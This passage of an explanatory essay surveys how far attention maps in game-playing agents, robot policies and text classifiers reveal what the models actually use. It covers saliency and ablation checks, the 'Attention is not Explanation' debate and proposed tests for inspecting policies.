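A query can therefore search by content, by location, or by both. If its location part is zero, it finds a certain kind of content wherever that is, and the location numbers in the answer give the position. If its content part is zero, it retrieves whatever is at a certain place. Most queries mix the two, and a cell's score is the sum of a "what" part and a "where" part. Because the softmax exponentiates this sum, a part that is larger by log 10, or about 2.3, multiplies the cell's weight by ten times as much as the other part does.

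Mott and colleagues coloured their maps to show this difference. In the racing game Enduro, one head scanned the horizon with a query that mixed content and location, then followed approaching cars mainly by content. Another covered the area in front of the player's car mainly by location. Both heads' maps may be bright on the same car, but the second would probably be just as bright if that stretch of road were empty. It is therefore misleading to say that the second head attends to the car, though this is a fair description of the first.

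### Scanning paths and trip-wires

In most games the agent attended to the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. Mott and colleagues say the agent attends to the score because it is important for estimating future reward. The network needs this estimate during training but doesn't use it to choose actions. So even when attention is a bottleneck, a bright spot in the attention map may mark information the network uses for an output other than the action.

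Two patterns look more like strategy. In Ms. Pacman and Alien, attention runs along the corridors that lead away from the player's character, and the agent takes or scans another path when a ghost is ahead. Mott and colleagues describe this as forward planning. In the second pattern, the agent acts when an object crosses a spot it is attending to, which Mott and colleagues call a trip-wire. In Breakout, attention spreads around the ball, then narrows to a spot on its path, and the paddle moves once the ball crosses that spot. In Space Invaders, two spots travel alongside the player's ship, and the ship dodges when a bullet crosses one of them.

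Their own saliency test complicates the planning story. They used blurring to make two saliency maps, one for the action probabilities π and one for the estimate of future reward V:

policy saliency = ½ ‖π(blurred frame) − π(frame)‖²

value saliency = ½ (V(blurred frame) − V(frame))²

In Ms. Pacman, the action probabilities responded mostly to blurring close to the player's character. The attention head that scanned further along the corridors matched the areas where blurring changed the reward estimate. This head may therefore help the agent judge how well the game is going without helping it choose a route. It could still affect later actions through the policy's memory, which a single-step test would miss.

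### Checks on the maps

The saliency test also served as a check on attention. The spots where blurring mattered lay close to the bright spots on the attention maps, and they were less concentrated in the agent without attention. Mott and colleagues judged the match by eye, from example frames and videos. They ran the agent for more than 200 untouched frames before blurring anything, so both recurrent networks still held clear information about the recent past. Agreement between the maps is therefore evidence only about what the agent takes from the current frame.

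In a second check, Mott and colleagues set every weight below 10% of a head's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. This can remove a lot of weight. If the brightest cell has a weight of 0.1, for example, 400 cells at 0.001 hold 40% of the weight, and the cutoff removes all of it. The agent then scored 88% of its normal result in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pacman, 116% in Seaquest and 98% in Space Invaders. Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade, but with 15 runs per setting, the uncertainties were between 11 and 29 percentage points, so the results are also consistent with a loss of a fifth in Breakout or Ms. Pacman. The check gives rough support for ignoring the dim areas of these maps, but it doesn't show that the agent needed all the bright ones.

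The most direct test was in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots fish that always appear at predictable times and places. Mott and colleagues pasted the image of a fish into the video at the start of an episode, when fish never appear. The agent attended to it, moved toward it, fired and turned away. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only as pixels, and the agent turned back and fired again. Only the fish had changed, so its pixels caused the shots. This is good evidence for the use claim about fish, though it comes from one illustrated sequence rather than a count over many. It doesn't show that the agent remembered the fish when it turned back, since the fish was still on the screen.

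Mott and colleagues also trained two agents whose attention did not depend on memory. One used the same queries on every frame. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the length of its key. The table gives their scores as a percentage of human performance.

| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6 | 225.7 | 547.5 |
| Asteroids | 541.1 | 88.0 | 126.4 |
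| Berzerk | 1153.9 | 285.3 | 334.1 |
| Enduro | 274.7 | 274.8 | 274.5 |
| Ms. Pacman | 414.3 | 198.4 | 199.6 |
| Seaquest | 28.2 | 1435.9 | 49.4 |
| Space Invaders | 3512.8 | 1798.1 | 2395.2 |
| Median | 541.1 | about 275 | about 275 |

Both lower medians are Enduro scores, and all three agents tie on Enduro. The drop in the median fairly summarizes five games, but Seaquest shows the opposite. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. The result may also vary a lot with training, because elsewhere they report 546.5% on Seaquest for the agent with queries from memory.

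This comparison shows that agents usually score higher when their queries come from memory. It doesn't test whether the attention maps are faithful, since the lower-scoring agents have the same bottleneck.

### How much of the screen feeds one cell

The main difficulty with these maps comes from the vision layers before the bottleneck. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so each looks like a patch of about 8 × 8 pixels on the overlay, but it also contains information that those layers mixed in from further away.

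The layer sizes in the appendix of Mott and colleagues are enough to calculate how far. If each input to a layer draws on a square r pixels wide, the inputs are d pixels apart, and the layer's filter covers k inputs in each direction, then each output draws on a square of width

r + (k − 1)d

| Stage | Filter | Spacing of inputs (pixels) | Width of the square behind one output (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
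| First convolution, stride 4 | 8 × 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Second convolution, stride 2 | 4 × 4 | 4 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 |
| Recurrent layer, current frame | 3 × 3 | 8 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 |
| Recurrent layer, one step back | 3 × 3 | 8 | 36 + 2 × 8 = 52 |
| Recurrent layer, n steps back | 3 × 3 | 8 | 36 + 16n |

A cell can therefore draw on 36 × 36 pixels of the current frame, about twenty times the area it appears to cover. (The main text of the paper mentions three convolutional layers where the appendix lists two. A third could not make the area smaller.)

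The area grows with each step into the past because the recurrent layer computes a cell's state partly from its neighbours' previous states, which depended in turn on their own neighbours' states one step earlier. Eight steps back, the square is 164 pixels wide, which is wider than the screen. Eleven steps back, it is also taller than the screen. The agent repeats each action for four frames, so eleven steps last about three quarters of a second at the usual 60 frames per second.

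These are upper limits, because training may leave the outer connections close to zero and the recurrent layer can learn to discard old information. But the layer sizes don't guarantee either, and the map doesn't show whether it happened. A bright cell therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the information came from that spot. In Breakout, the cell at the trip-wire could already contain the ball's position and direction while the ball is still some distance away. The agent may be attending to that cell to read a prediction from the vision layers, rather than to detect the ball's arrival.

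The recurrent layer also acts as memory before the bottleneck. If a bullet flickers off the screen for a frame, the cell where it was may still contain information about it, and a head can attend to that cell even though the image there is black.

Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, addressed part of this problem by colouring the whole square of pixels that each cell draws on in proportion to the cell's attention, instead of stretching the grid to fit the screen. The resulting maps are blurrier but more accurate. They also designed vision layers in which each cell draws on a smaller square. This made the maps much sharper, but the agent with these layers scored lower.

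Part of the loss in score probably came from summing the cells after attention, which the sharper design had to do to fit in memory. When Nikulin and colleagues added the same summation to their standard agent, its average score fell from 5,094 to 1,917 in Enduro and from 624 to 520 in Breakout. They suspect that summing destroys information about positions, which Mott and colleagues' location numbers are meant to preserve.

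### Passing on positions alone

An agent can avoid the mixing problem if it selects pieces of the original picture. AttentionAgent, which Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built for a car-racing game and a Doom level, does this with a very strict bottleneck. It shrinks the frame to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 × 7 pixels. Each patch gets a query and a key of four numbers, and the softmax gives the weight Aᵢⱼ that patch i puts on patch j. The agent then computes

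importance of patch j = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

The attention weights from each patch to all the patches sum to 1, and a patch's importance is the total weight it receives. The agent selects the ten most important patches. Its controller, a recurrent network with 16 units, receives only the coordinates of their centres (20 numbers), not their contents.

Backpropagation can't pass through a top-ten list, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent by evolution, trying many slightly different versions and moving the parameters toward those that scored best. The whole agent has 3,667 parameters. It averaged 914 in the racing game, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 in Doom, where the threshold is 750.

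The selected patches mostly lie where a person would expect. In the racing game, they follow the edge of the road and shift to a bend before the car turns. In Doom, where the player must dodge fireballs, they cover fireballs and monsters. They also cover the player's portrait at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the portrait as a fixed point to judge its distance from the fireballs, but they did not test this.

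They tested whether changes to the scenery affect the trained agent. The table gives its mean scores in the racing game over 100 episodes, without retraining.

| Agent | Original | Altered colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Evolved end to end | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| Standard policy gradient | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

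The world model does worst with the bars and the blob. Its vision network learned to reconstruct the entire picture, so it has to represent every object in view, even irrelevant ones. In Doom, AttentionAgent scored 1,120 with a different floor and 1,035 with a block of text on the screen, while the world model fell from 959 to under 250. With higher walls, AttentionAgent's score dropped by 191, from 1,125 to 934. The drop is more than twice its standard error, so the higher walls probably affect the agent somewhat.

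These results are evidence that the agent makes little use of the altered parts of the scene. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit this kind of agent and did not alter the important objects.

The agent failed under other changes. With a fake lane added beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove on it. When an online video replaced the grass, the selected patches moved to a cat and the car stopped. With random noise as the background, the agent selected only noise and scored −58.

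Tang and colleagues then trained a new agent from scratch on the noisy background. It also selected only noise and never the road, but it scored 577 with ten patches and 660 with twenty. *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) reports that the agent seems to estimate where the lane is from the number of selected patches on each side of the screen. Because no selected patch shows the road, the controller can locate it only from the gap it leaves among the patches. An inspector would see an agent that attends to noise and ignores the road, although it seems to steer by the road's position.

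The bottleneck blocks the contents of an unselected patch, but that patch can still affect the action. Its votes can change which ten patches are selected, even if it is never among them, and the selection itself carries information because it determines the coordinates.

### A fireball that may not matter

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the obvious explanation for why AttentionAgent attends to fireballs, which is that they kill the player. The paper's agent divides the picture into regions of similar colour instead of square patches. It describes each region by eleven numbers, covering features such as size, shape and colour, and passes on the coordinates of a single region.

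In the racing game, this agent points to the smaller area of grass, which is usually on the side the car has to turn toward. It scored 910, compared with 889 for AttentionAgent trained on the same reduced budget.

In Doom it scored 931 to AttentionAgent's 959, a difference that is not statistically significant. But it had no information about fireballs, because they vanish when the agent reduces the picture to eight colours. Instead, the agent selects the monster furthest to the right and moves rhythmically from side to side. The monsters aim at the player's current position, so constant movement avoids most of the fireballs.

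Pinto and Tavares suggest that AttentionAgent's controller may also rely on rhythmic movement and ignore the coordinates of the fireballs it selects. If so, the agent attends to fireballs without using their positions, even though only 20 numbers pass through the bottleneck.

Equal scores are weak evidence for this, because two different strategies can be equally good. A larger version of AttentionAgent, which passes on ten regions, scored 1,193 and seemed to react more to fireballs, so the information can probably help. Because AttentionAgent's bottleneck is narrow, the question would be easy to settle by altering one fireball's coordinates on their way to the controller and checking whether the player's movement changes.

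### When an added objective shapes attention

The bottleneck agents above learned what to attend to only from their performance. Many newer systems add a term for attention itself to the training objective, much as the look-at reward for simulated humanoids did for gaze. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, explains that the gradient from reward reaches the attention weights only through the model's outputs, while the gradient from an added term acts on them directly. The added term can therefore move attention onto something that later layers ignore.

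*Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) derives such a term from the agent's own returns. Its "gaze" is a set of attention weights over a fixed camera image. The weights form a single oval spot that fades outward like a bell curve. The network sets the spot with five numbers, two for position and three for width and tilt, and multiplies the image features by the weights before the policy receives them.

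The added objective starts from the idea that if two scenes look alike but lead to different returns, whatever distinguishes them probably matters. For a stored scene, the program finds the 16 most similar ones. It takes one with a high return (+) and one with a low return (−), and calculates

loss = max(0, D(scene, +) − D(scene, −) + 0.5)

where D is a measure of how different two scenes are after the gaze weights have been applied. Suppose the distances are 0.3 and 0.4. The loss is then 0.4, and training shifts the spot. If the second distance is 0.9 in the new position, the loss is zero and the spot can stay where it is. A separate penalty keeps the spot close to a preset size.

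On simulated robot tasks, this helped most when the task was difficult or the scene cluttered. When poking a cube with a peg, the agent reached 50% success 2.4 times as fast as one without attention. With distracting objects on the table, its success rate reached about 90%, while the same agent without the added objective levelled off below 80%. Lee and colleagues note that the method needs rewards that vary between episodes and misses motion because it compares single frames.

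This agent's gaze spot supports weaker conclusions than its performance might suggest. The spot is compact by design, so its shape is not evidence that the agent concentrates on one thing. If the task depends on two distant objects, a single oval has to leave one out or stretch across the space between them. The spot's position partly reflects what predicts return, which can differ from what the policy uses. For example, if a lamp lit up whenever the cube was near its target, the lamp would separate good scenes from bad ones very well, and the loss could draw the spot toward the lamp even if the policy never used it.

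An added term can also come from human gaze. *GazeAct* (2026) describes robot policies trained to match their attention to recordings of where people looked. On four tasks, a weak penalty for departing from human gaze raised the average success rate from 64% to about 77%. A penalty ten times as strong removed the gain, and a very strong one lowered success to about 38%. The penalty also concentrated previously diffuse attention maps on buttons, syringes and other relevant objects. The maps became more plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because training rewarded similarity to human gaze.

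In *ActGaze*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a target for attention by blurring parts of the camera images and measuring how much worse a trained robot policy then predicted the correct action. They trained a small network to predict which regions matter by this measure, then trained the policy's attention to match the network's predictions. A score for how well attention matched hand-drawn boxes around the relevant objects rose from 16.3% to 35.7%, and average success on four precise assembly tasks rose from 77.0% to 91.5%.

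The original policy succeeded three times in four with an alignment score of only 16.3%, so attention outside the boxes did not reliably predict failure. Training should make the new maps agree better with what blurring reveals, so a blurring test no longer independently confirms them. If the original policy relied on an irrelevant cue, blurring would identify that cue as important, and the training could preserve it.

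*Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to selecting pieces of the original image. Its system, Seeker, learns an attention map by predicting the actions in human demonstrations. It keeps the fewest patches that hold more than 80% of the attention, draws a box around them, and passes only that crop to a separate policy. Because the crop consists of pixels, the policy receives nothing else from that camera image except what the box's position and size convey. In simulation, Seeker's average success rate was 62.6%, compared with 42.6% for the best alternative in the same setup. A policy that received the full image and the box's coordinates reached only 39.4%, so the benefit comes from removing the rest of the image.

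Here too, the neat box results partly from how the system was trained. Action prediction alone often gave broad maps, so Zhuang and colleagues added a term that penalises attention outside a tighter box learned by a second network. They also found that training does little to make the system locate an object when it can predict the next movement from the arm's position.

The robot's other inputs can also affect where the box goes. When Zhuang and colleagues trained Seeker on a fixed camera and a wrist camera together, the box in the fixed view sometimes moved on to the next object while the hand was still working with the current one. They attribute this to the wrist camera, which already had the current object in view. Someone looking only at the fixed view would think the robot had stopped attending to the object in its hand.

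## Whether attention weights explain a decision

An attention map at a bottleneck shows in what proportions a policy mixed its inputs. A different map might still have led to the same action. Suppose a policy mixes two inputs with values v₁ and v₂ and puts a weight of w on the first. The output is

wv₁ + (1 − w)v₂ = v₂ + w(v₁ − v₂)

If the two values are equal, the last term is zero and every w gives the same output. The map could be bright on the first input, on the second or on both, and the policy would act the same way. If the values are 0.8 and 0.9, no choice of weights can change the output by more than 0.1.

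With three or more inputs, different attention weights can give the same output even when the values are not similar. For values of 0, 0.5 and 1, the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45) both give 0.5, although they highlight different inputs. In the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, each head has 540 weights and returns 184 numbers. An alternative set of weights would have to reproduce those 184 numbers and sum to one, so it would have to meet 185 conditions. That leaves at least 355 independent directions in which the weights could shift slightly without changing the head's output to the rest of the policy. How far they could shift depends on the values in that frame.

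In 2019, researchers began to argue about whether this freedom prevents attention weights from explaining a decision. They worked with text classifiers, networks that read a document and label it.

### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks on ten sets of English texts, from film reviews to hospital records. In their main design, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions, so its state at each word can contain information from all the others. Attention then mixes these states, and a final layer turns the mixture into a prediction. They argued that if the attention weights explain the prediction, those weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

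"Attention is not Explanation" compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention weight and one by gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged 0.37, so the rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of pairs, compared with half by chance. For distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, τ averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Rankings by the effect of deleting each word agreed with the attention rankings about as weakly.

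Agreement was much better when the network processed each word separately before attention, with τ rising to about 0.65 on IMDb. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the low agreement comes from the recurrent network, which mixes words together before attention weights them. The same doubt applies to the vision layers of Mott and colleagues' agent. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the correlations are limited, because gradients are not a ground truth and the ranking of the many irrelevant words in a long text is mostly noise.

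Next, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network the same. In one negative film review, the word "waste" stood out on the attention map, and the network gave the review a probability of 0.01 of being positive. Shuffling the weights among the words typically changed this probability by 0.006. They also searched, one text at a time, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the prediction almost the same. For this review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the probability was still 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum.

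The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the network had detected diabetes, changing the attention weights changed its prediction a lot, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. An Atari frame with a single bullet in it may be more like this case than like a film review, where the opinion is spread over many words.

Tutek and Šnajder explain why the weights usually mattered so little. The final layer of these classifiers is linear, so the network's score for a text is the weighted average of the scores that each word's state would get by itself. On a task of sorting world news from business news, a single state gave the correct label an average probability of 0.887. Most states already contained the answer, so changing their weights made little difference. Tutek and Šnajder then added a training term that kept each state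 close to its own word. The average probability fell to 0.615, and shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 14.6 points instead of 3.9. When they instead stacked three recurrent layers in the original design, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.1 points.

An inspector could likewise give a policy's later layers one cell's value at a time and see whether every value leads to the same action. This would be only a rough guide for an agent like Mott and colleagues', because its later layers are not linear, so the output for a mixture of values is not the average of the outputs for each value.

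### Removing the inputs with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that weights indicate the importance of the attention layer's inputs, whatever earlier layers had mixed into them. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted product reviews, film reviews and questions into five or ten categories. In the main design, the last attention layer was applied to whole sentences.

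Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label. In another 8% to 12%, only removing the top-weighted sentence changed it.

Part of the reason is redundancy. A question about football may mention the sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Similarly, if a game-playing policy can locate a ball from either the ball itself or its shadow, removing one may leave the action unchanged even though the policy uses both. So a removal that has no effect shows only that the policy did not need that input on that frame.

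Serrano and Smith removed inputs one at a time until the label changed. If attention weights rank inputs by importance, removing the highest-weighted inputs first should change the label after few removals. In every network that combined each input with its context before attention, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by weight at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In networks without this mixing, weights did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

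*CVTA* (2026), which describes a forecasting model for irregularly timed measurements, reports a result that looks more favourable, using the same kind of removal on clinical data. Masking the three variables with the largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while masking the least attended ones had almost no effect. The paper takes this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The result does support the coarser claim that heavily weighted variables matter more on average than lightly weighted ones. Serrano and Smith found much the same for single weights, but they doubted whether weights identify the inputs that a particular decision depends on. An average error over many predictions doesn't settle that.

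### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using layers that were trained with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those layers and chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. An average film review has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that some other weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also hold that attention offers *an* explanation of a prediction, not necessarily the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

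They proposed four tests. The simplest is to fix all the weights at the same value and train the network again. The middle column of the table below gives the resulting drop in F1 points. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which Tutek and Šnajder trained very similar networks with ordinary attention and substituted equal weights afterwards.

| Task | Loss when trained with equal weights | Loss when equal weights replace learned ones |
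|---|---|---|
| World or business news | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| IMDb film reviews | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 3.9 | 21.6 |
| Diabetes or not | 6.9 | entire score |

Training a network with equal attention weights shows whether the task requires learned attention. The two topic-sorting tasks hardly require it, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them as evidence for either side, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Replacing a trained network's attention weights with equal ones shows whether that network depends on them. The two tests can give very different results. A network trained with equal weights can recognise diabetes fairly well, but one trained with learned attention fails completely when its weights are made equal. This may be partly because its final layer then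 receives mixtures unlike any it received in training.

In the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary by training eight networks that differed only in their random seed. The weights were similar across seeds for single-sentence sentiment. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found no longer looked unusual.

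The third test used a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On IMDb it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights taken from the recurrent network. The recurrent network's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. But the result does not establish faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the recurrent network could put large weights on informative words and still base its prediction on information that its states had already spread across the whole text.

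For the last test, they trained whole networks to reproduce the original's predictions while attending differently. This was harder than choosing weights separately for each text, because predictions drifted more for the same change in attention. They still obtained networks on all four remaining tasks that classified about as well as the original, with an average divergence from its attention weights above 0.4. On IMDb, one network reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, with an F1 score of 0.905 against the original's 0.902. When the simpler network used this network's weights, it scored only 0.700, worse than with equal weights. On the anaemia task, the simpler network did as well with such weights as with the original's.

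The reply weakens Jain and Wallace's demonstration but confirms part of their conclusion. Two complete networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, so an inspector can't infer from an agent's good play that it must attend to the enemy. Each network's attention map may still represent that network accurately, since the two may have reached their predictions in different ways. Finding out whether it does requires testing that particular network. Tutek and Šnajder note that developers can also train attention weights to mislead an observer about what a model relies on.

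Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The statement that an agent's attention head put 70% of its weight on the enemy is true by definition, but saying that the agent dodged because of this implies that it might not have dodged with other weights. Jain and Wallace tested this kind of implication in text models.

### Weights have no sign

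An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether an input counted for or against the decision. Suppose a ship's score for moving left is a weighted sum of two inputs. A bullet on the left has a weight of 0.7 and a value of −1, and a gap in the enemy line has a weight of 0.3 and a value of +3. The score is −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, and the ship moves left. The attention map is brightest on the bullet, even though the bullet lowered the score for moving left.

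*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens by removing the input with the largest weight and checking whether the model's confidence in its original answer rose. A rise meant the input had been counting against that answer. In the example above, removing the bullet and rescaling would raise the score from 0.2 to 3.

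The input with the largest weight counted against the answer in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about photographs. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, the explanation had the wrong sign in only 2%, 3% and 6% of cases. The test treats a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so these rates don't measure how misleading the attention maps were. Still, the errors mean that knowing an agent attended to a bullet isn't enough to tell whether the bullet made its ship move closer or away. Adding layers generally made the sign errors more frequent, which is a reason to expect them in large policies.

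### The dispute in recent work

Researchers still disagree about how far the 2019 results justify treating attention as an explanation. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation of how a model works. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) also sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but checks its attention scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences of a legal case and observing the predictions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, are more demanding and treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by changing the network, for example by removing attention heads.

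*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a reason for the stricter view. It examines language models that sometimes use a word they were told not to use. When the word was most tempting, the models put 1.1% of their attention on its mention in the instruction when they failed and 1.2% when they succeeded. The words "Do not" got 0.6% either way. These figures are too similar to predict which answers would break the rule, but they are averages over many heads and layers, so a single head might have behaved differently in the failures. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that shows where information could flow, but not whether the model used it.

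### Whether maps help the people who read them

Even a faithful map is useful only if people can learn from it. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested whether they can, with 180 people who had no background in computer vision. Participants studied a network that identifies birds in photographs. One group saw only the network's answers, five also saw heat maps made by different methods, and three saw other kinds of explanation.

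The participants then predicted which images the network would get right or wrong. This is a better measure than asking whether they trusted the network, because it gives credit for expecting a mistake. None of the heat maps significantly changed how well people predicted, compared with seeing no explanation. People did better when they saw which concepts had influenced the answer, or how the image would have to change for the network to answer differently. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

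Akula and Zhu also showed people three networks of different quality on images that all three classified correctly. Heat maps did not help people identify the better network. This matters to anyone choosing between two trained agents by looking at where they attend.

The title claims more than the study can support. All five heat maps were saliency maps, and the network had no attention weights. Akula and Zhu also assumed, based on earlier research, that such maps are faithful in image classification, and did not test this on their network. The result is still a reason for caution about showing saliency maps to beginners, but it leaves open what an experienced engineer could learn from an agent's attention weights.

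### Three checks for a policy

The tests from text classification can be adapted to an agent, with some changes.

One test is to fix the attention weights and train the agent again. If an agent with equal weights earns as much reward as the original, the task doesn't require learned attention, and the attention map is weak evidence of how the agent succeeds. A large drop in reward is harder to interpret. In the design of Mott and colleagues, equal weights would average the location numbers over the whole screen and give the same result on every frame. The agent would lose most of its information about where things are, so almost any attention would do better. A stricter baseline is a fixed map, such as the trained agent's average weights over many frames, which tests whether moving attention from frame to frame helps. Mott and colleagues' comparison with agents that had fixed queries or none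 doesn't test this, because those agents' weights could still change with the picture.

An inspector can train agents from other seeds and compare their attention maps. The agents soon reach different situations when they play, so the inspector should give them all the same recorded frames and actions. If half of them attend to the score display and half don't, and all play equally well, the task doesn't require attention to the score, though an individual agent may still use it.

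**Swap the weights and compare actions.** On a recorded frame, the inspector shuffles one head's weights, keeps everything else the same and compares the action probabilities before (π) and after (π′):

change = ½ Σₐ |π(a) − π′(a)|

If the probabilities of left, right and stay change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the difference is 0.3. Using weights from another frame is a milder change than shuffling them, because the agent produced those weights itself. The new weights also have to differ enough from the originals to matter. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) checks this in language models, confirming that 16% to 24% of the attention has moved before testing for a change in behaviour.

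Unlike a classifier, which answers once, an agent keeps acting. Swapping its attention weights may leave the current action unchanged but still alter what enters its memory, so that in a game, for example, its ship dodges the wrong way a second later. The inspector should continue the episode after the swap and compare it with an unaltered run that uses the same starting point and random numbers.

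AttentionAgent's controller receives patch coordinates instead of a weighted average, so similar values can't cancel out a change in the weights. If the swap changes which patches the agent selects, the controller's input also changes. If the action still stays the same, that is evidence that the controller did not need those coordinates on that frame.

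## Inspecting transformer policies with many layers and heads

Many recent robot policies are transformers with dozens of attention layers and no single bottleneck to inspect. The vision-language-action model π0.5, for example, takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its vision-language model processes the images and instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert refines random numbers into a plan of the robot's next 50 movements. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a version whose action expert has 18 layers and refines each plan in ten steps. That makes 180 attention maps per plan, even after averaging the heads in each layer.

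### What one layer's map leaves out

A transformer works on tokens, lists of numbers that each start out describing one word, one image patch or one planned movement. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer updates every token i in two steps:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σₕ Wₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼₕ vⱼₕ

xᵢ ← xᵢ + F(xᵢ)

In the upper line, each head h takes a sum of the tokens' values v, weighted by its attention weights A, and a matrix W turns the result into a change to the token. In the lower line, a small network F processes each token separately. An attention map shows only A and leaves out v, W and F.

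Both steps add to the old xᵢ instead of replacing it. This shortcut, called a residual connection, lets a token carry information from an early layer to a late one without further attention. If an action token picks up a cup's position in layer 3, the maps for layers 4 to 18 may all show little attention to the cup, even though its position still reaches the action. *STAR* (2026) alters a robot policy's hidden states while the policy runs. The attention maps at layers 13, 16 and 18 look much the same with or without this change, and the share of attention on the task's object barely changes.

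Tokens also pick up information from other tokens as they pass through the layers, so they no longer represent only their original input. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) demonstrates this in π0.5 by copying tokens between runs. Suppose two runs start from the same picture of an apple and a banana, but one instruction names the apple and the other the banana. Copying image tokens from a middle layer of the banana run into the apple run redirects the arm toward the banana. Since the pictures were identical, the image tokens must contain information from the instruction. Attention to an image patch in these layers may therefore retrieve which object to take as well as what the patch looks like.

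Heads within a layer differ too. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) logged every head of π0.5 over four episodes and found that only a few put much weight on the object the robot was about to handle or the place where it was about to put that object. The paper's safety filter uses the highest-scoring head, head 3 of layer 12. That is reasonable for predicting the robot's target, since a head can indicate the target without causing the robot to choose it. The same head would be poor evidence that the policy as a whole attends to its target, because it was selected for attending to the target. *Action QFormer* (2026) found some heads of a robot policy concentrated near the target and others on irrelevant regions, a difference that averaging over heads would hide.

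### Attention sinks and value-weighted norms

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it. Trained transformers often put most of the weight on an attention sink, a token that draws large weights but contributes little to the output. Zheng and colleagues cite measurements of several language models in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention, on average, in over 90% of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this is useful because it keeps the other tokens from blending together too much. In models that process images, sinks can also form on patches with little content (*BOS Summary*, 2026), so high attention on a blank wall may not mean that the policy is tracking the wall.

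A simple correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the value it applies to:

contribution of token j = wⱼ‖vⱼ‖

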